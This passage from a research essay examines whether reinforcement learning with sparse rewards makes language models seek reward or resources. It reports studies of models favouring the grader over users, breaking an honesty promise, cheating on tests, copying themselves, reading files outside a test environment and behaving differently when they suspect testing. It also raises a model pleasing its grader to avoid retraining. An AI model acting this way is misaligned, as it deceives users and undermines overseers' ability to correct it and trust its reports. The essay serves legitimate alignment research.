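Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. The prompt also encouraged role-play by giving each agent a name, an age and a list of descendants, and by asking for its "thoughts and feelings." One attacker's message to its victim included the line "I am forced to attack due to my low energy."

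They also argue that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it attacked less when told it was in a game. But role-play would explain this equally well, since mentioning a game suggests a different kind of story. An agent that kills because it is imitating a story could still be dangerous if it controlled something real. But if imitation is the cause, the behavior could appear in a model never trained on rewards.

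*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compared training methods more directly by testing whether models trained directly with reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, pursue instrumental goals more than models trained on human feedback. In one example, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. But finished models differ in many other ways, including size, data and safety training, so even a clear difference between the two groups would not show that rewards caused it, let alone that sparse rewards did.

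### Reward-seeking during one training run

Comparing versions of the same model from different stages of training avoids most of these problems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that wants to please its grader and a model that wants to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behavior. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed:

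1. They wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the code.

If each copy writes in the style the documents described as the grader's preference, the model favors the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents described only what the grader and users preferred, not how AI systems behave, so the model couldn't simply imitate behavior described in them. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and change its behavior. They also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users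 or OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents described a conflict between two of the others, the results changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that later versions sided more with the grader just because they were better at learning from documents.

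In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could complete its task only by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate even before reading any of the documents. It became almost completely honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model aiming only to finish the task would have kept breaking the promise whatever the grader rewarded, so this change is strong evidence of reward-seeking in this test.

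Cruder measures changed much less. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and chose their final action to satisfy the grader in 39 to 42 percent. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request after seeing a note that the grader rewarded even numbers.

A flawed grader can strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

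These results show that reward-seeking can increase during reinforcement learning, but they don't show that sparse rewards cause the increase. The late version of o3 had received more training than the early version, but its rewards were no sparser. A model rewarded at every step would also have an incentive to satisfy its grader.

The increase may not be universal either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that rewarding a model for correct answers isn't enough on its own to produce reward-seeking, though it doesn't refute the original result, because Olmo and o3 differ in many ways.

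### How training spreads a habit it doesn't reward

A habit can become more common in training even if no reward is attached to it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait between generations:

change in T = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and T is the average of s over all the model's answers. A training step multiplies an answer's probability by ω. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. This form applies to traits visible in the answer itself.

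Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10 percent of its attempts. It succeeds in 40 percent of those attempts and in 20 percent of the others, so it succeeds 22 percent of the time overall. If training kept only the successful attempts and copied them equally, the share that involve thinking about the grader would rise from 10 to about 18 percent, and a second round would raise it to about 31 percent. Real training moves this share in the same direction, but by much less at each step.

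Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't cause success. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and gave some answers a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it tended to occur in good answers and less common when it tended to occur in bad ones. The equation also closely tracked changes in a small language model's tendency to follow users' wrong hints on arithmetic questions, even though the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct.

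Gathering resources could spread this way too. If successful attempts use extra computing time more often than failed ones, training will make that behavior more common, whether or not the extra time helped. But the equation doesn't determine which habits will be linked to success, and it applies to frequent rewards as well as rare ones.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues present a framework for measuring how strongly different training pressures make traits more common. The blog post *Physics of RL* proposes that one possible pressure, more varied training, makes reward-seeking more likely.

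For example, suppose a model gets 10,000 training attempts and needs about 100 attempts in an environment to learn a trick that works only there. With 10 environments, it gets 1,000 attempts in each and can learn every trick. With 1,000 environments, it gets only 10 in each and learns none. But a general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, can improve with all 10,000 attempts.

The post explores this idea by simulating a mathematical toy model. Variety led to more reward-seeking in the simulations if thinking about reward gave the model an advantage on average and carried over to new environments at least as well as local skills did. According to the post, the same reasoning could apply to power-seeking if it helped in enough of the training environments.

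Useful skills also benefit from varied training. A reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic, which isn't reward-seeking, works in many environments too. The prediction therefore depends on whether thinking about the grader brings more reward than doing the task well. When the grader is accurate, thinking about it may add very little reward.

The prediction is also about the variety of tasks, not the rarity of rewards. Rare rewards might still matter indirectly, because a local trick that doesn't often succeed takes more attempts to learn. But a general strategy also needs some successes before training can strengthen it.

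### Four explanations

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 read files outside its test environment during external testing, and rated the incident as low severity. Tests may not show how often a model would do this outside testing, because models can recognize that they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has influenced the results of alignment tests.

Access to files is a kind of resource, but a model that takes it doesn't necessarily want resources for their own sake. Suppose a coding agent takes computing time that nobody assigned to it. It could have done so for any of four reasons:

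- **Imitation:** it is acting like the people or fictional AI systems in its training text.
- **Finishing the task:** it needs the time to do what the user asked.
- **Seeking reward:** it believes the grader will reward the result.
- **Valuing resources:** it treats computing time as worth having, whatever the task.

Only the last is the general drive for power that the theorems are meant to explain. Trying to finish the task seems a better explanation than a drive for power for much of the rule-breaking that companies have reported. In its document on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes rule-breaking in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored, and judges that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal.

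*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It argues that if a training environment selects only for finishing the task, it favors a policy that always takes the action that finishes the task, whatever objectives the agent started with. An agent with such a policy might break rules to finish the task, but it would have no use for resources that didn't help it do so.

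Researchers could separate the explanations by changing the situation and checking whether the agent still takes the computing time.

| Explanation | The prompt no longer resembles a survival story | The extra time can't help with the task | The model believes the grader penalizes taking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Takes it less often | Little change | Little change |
| Finishing the task | Little change | Stops | Little change |
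| Seeking reward | Little change | Stops | Stops |
| Valuing resources | Little change | Continues | Continues, or waits until no grader is present |

The last row is the hardest to test. A model that values resources might please its grader for now to avoid being retrained, so it would look like one that simply seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers both. Telling them apart requires a situation in which the model believes nobody is grading it, which is hard to create because models increasingly suspect they are being tested.

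The explanations can also combine. A model may first learn a behavior from text, and training on rewards may then make it more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, including a "rich-get-richer" effect. Researchers therefore need to test the model both before and after reinforcement learning.

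### Changing only how often rewards arrive

Researchers could test whether sparse rewards cause any of this by training copies of one model on the same tasks and changing only how often the rewards arrive. For example, if each task is to write a program that must pass 20 tests, the model in the sparse version gets 1 point if all 20 pass and nothing otherwise.

A dense version of the reward could give the model 0.05 points as each of the 20 tests passes, then take them all back at the end if any test still fails. Without discounting, every attempt would earn the same total as under the sparse reward, either 1 or 0, and only the timing would differ. The training algorithm would therefore have to use the rewards at each step, because one that used only totals would treat the sparse and dense versions identically. Letting the model keep 0.05 points for each test passed would be worse because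 it would also change the goal. A program that passes 15 tests would earn 0.75 points instead of nothing, and the threshold that can make gambling worthwhile would disappear.

The model with frequent rewards would probably learn faster, and a more skilled model may need extra computing time less often. Researchers should therefore compare the models at equal skill as well as after equal training. They should also run both on a narrow and a wide range of tasks, because *Physics of RL* predicts that task variety matters.

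*TRACE* (2026), which describes agents that investigate data to find the cause of a change, shows how a comparison of this kind can reveal side effects. Adding a reward for fully correct answers to a partial-credit reward raised the share of fully correct answers from 60 to 76 percent. But in the 20 cases where there was no signal to find, the share fell from 64 to 49 percent. With so few cases, the fall may be partly chance. The experiment measured only task performance, so it provides no evidence about resource gathering.

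Measuring rare behavior would take many more tests. If one model took unneeded computing time in 3 percent of tests and another in 6 percent, researchers would need about 750 tests of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also need to repeat each training run several times, because runs with identical settings can produce different behavior.

If models trained on sparse rewards took extra computing time only when it helped with the task, they were probably trying to finish the task or get reward. If they also took extra time when it was useless and they believed the grader would penalize them for taking it, that would be much stronger evidence that sparse rewards had taught them to value resources in general.
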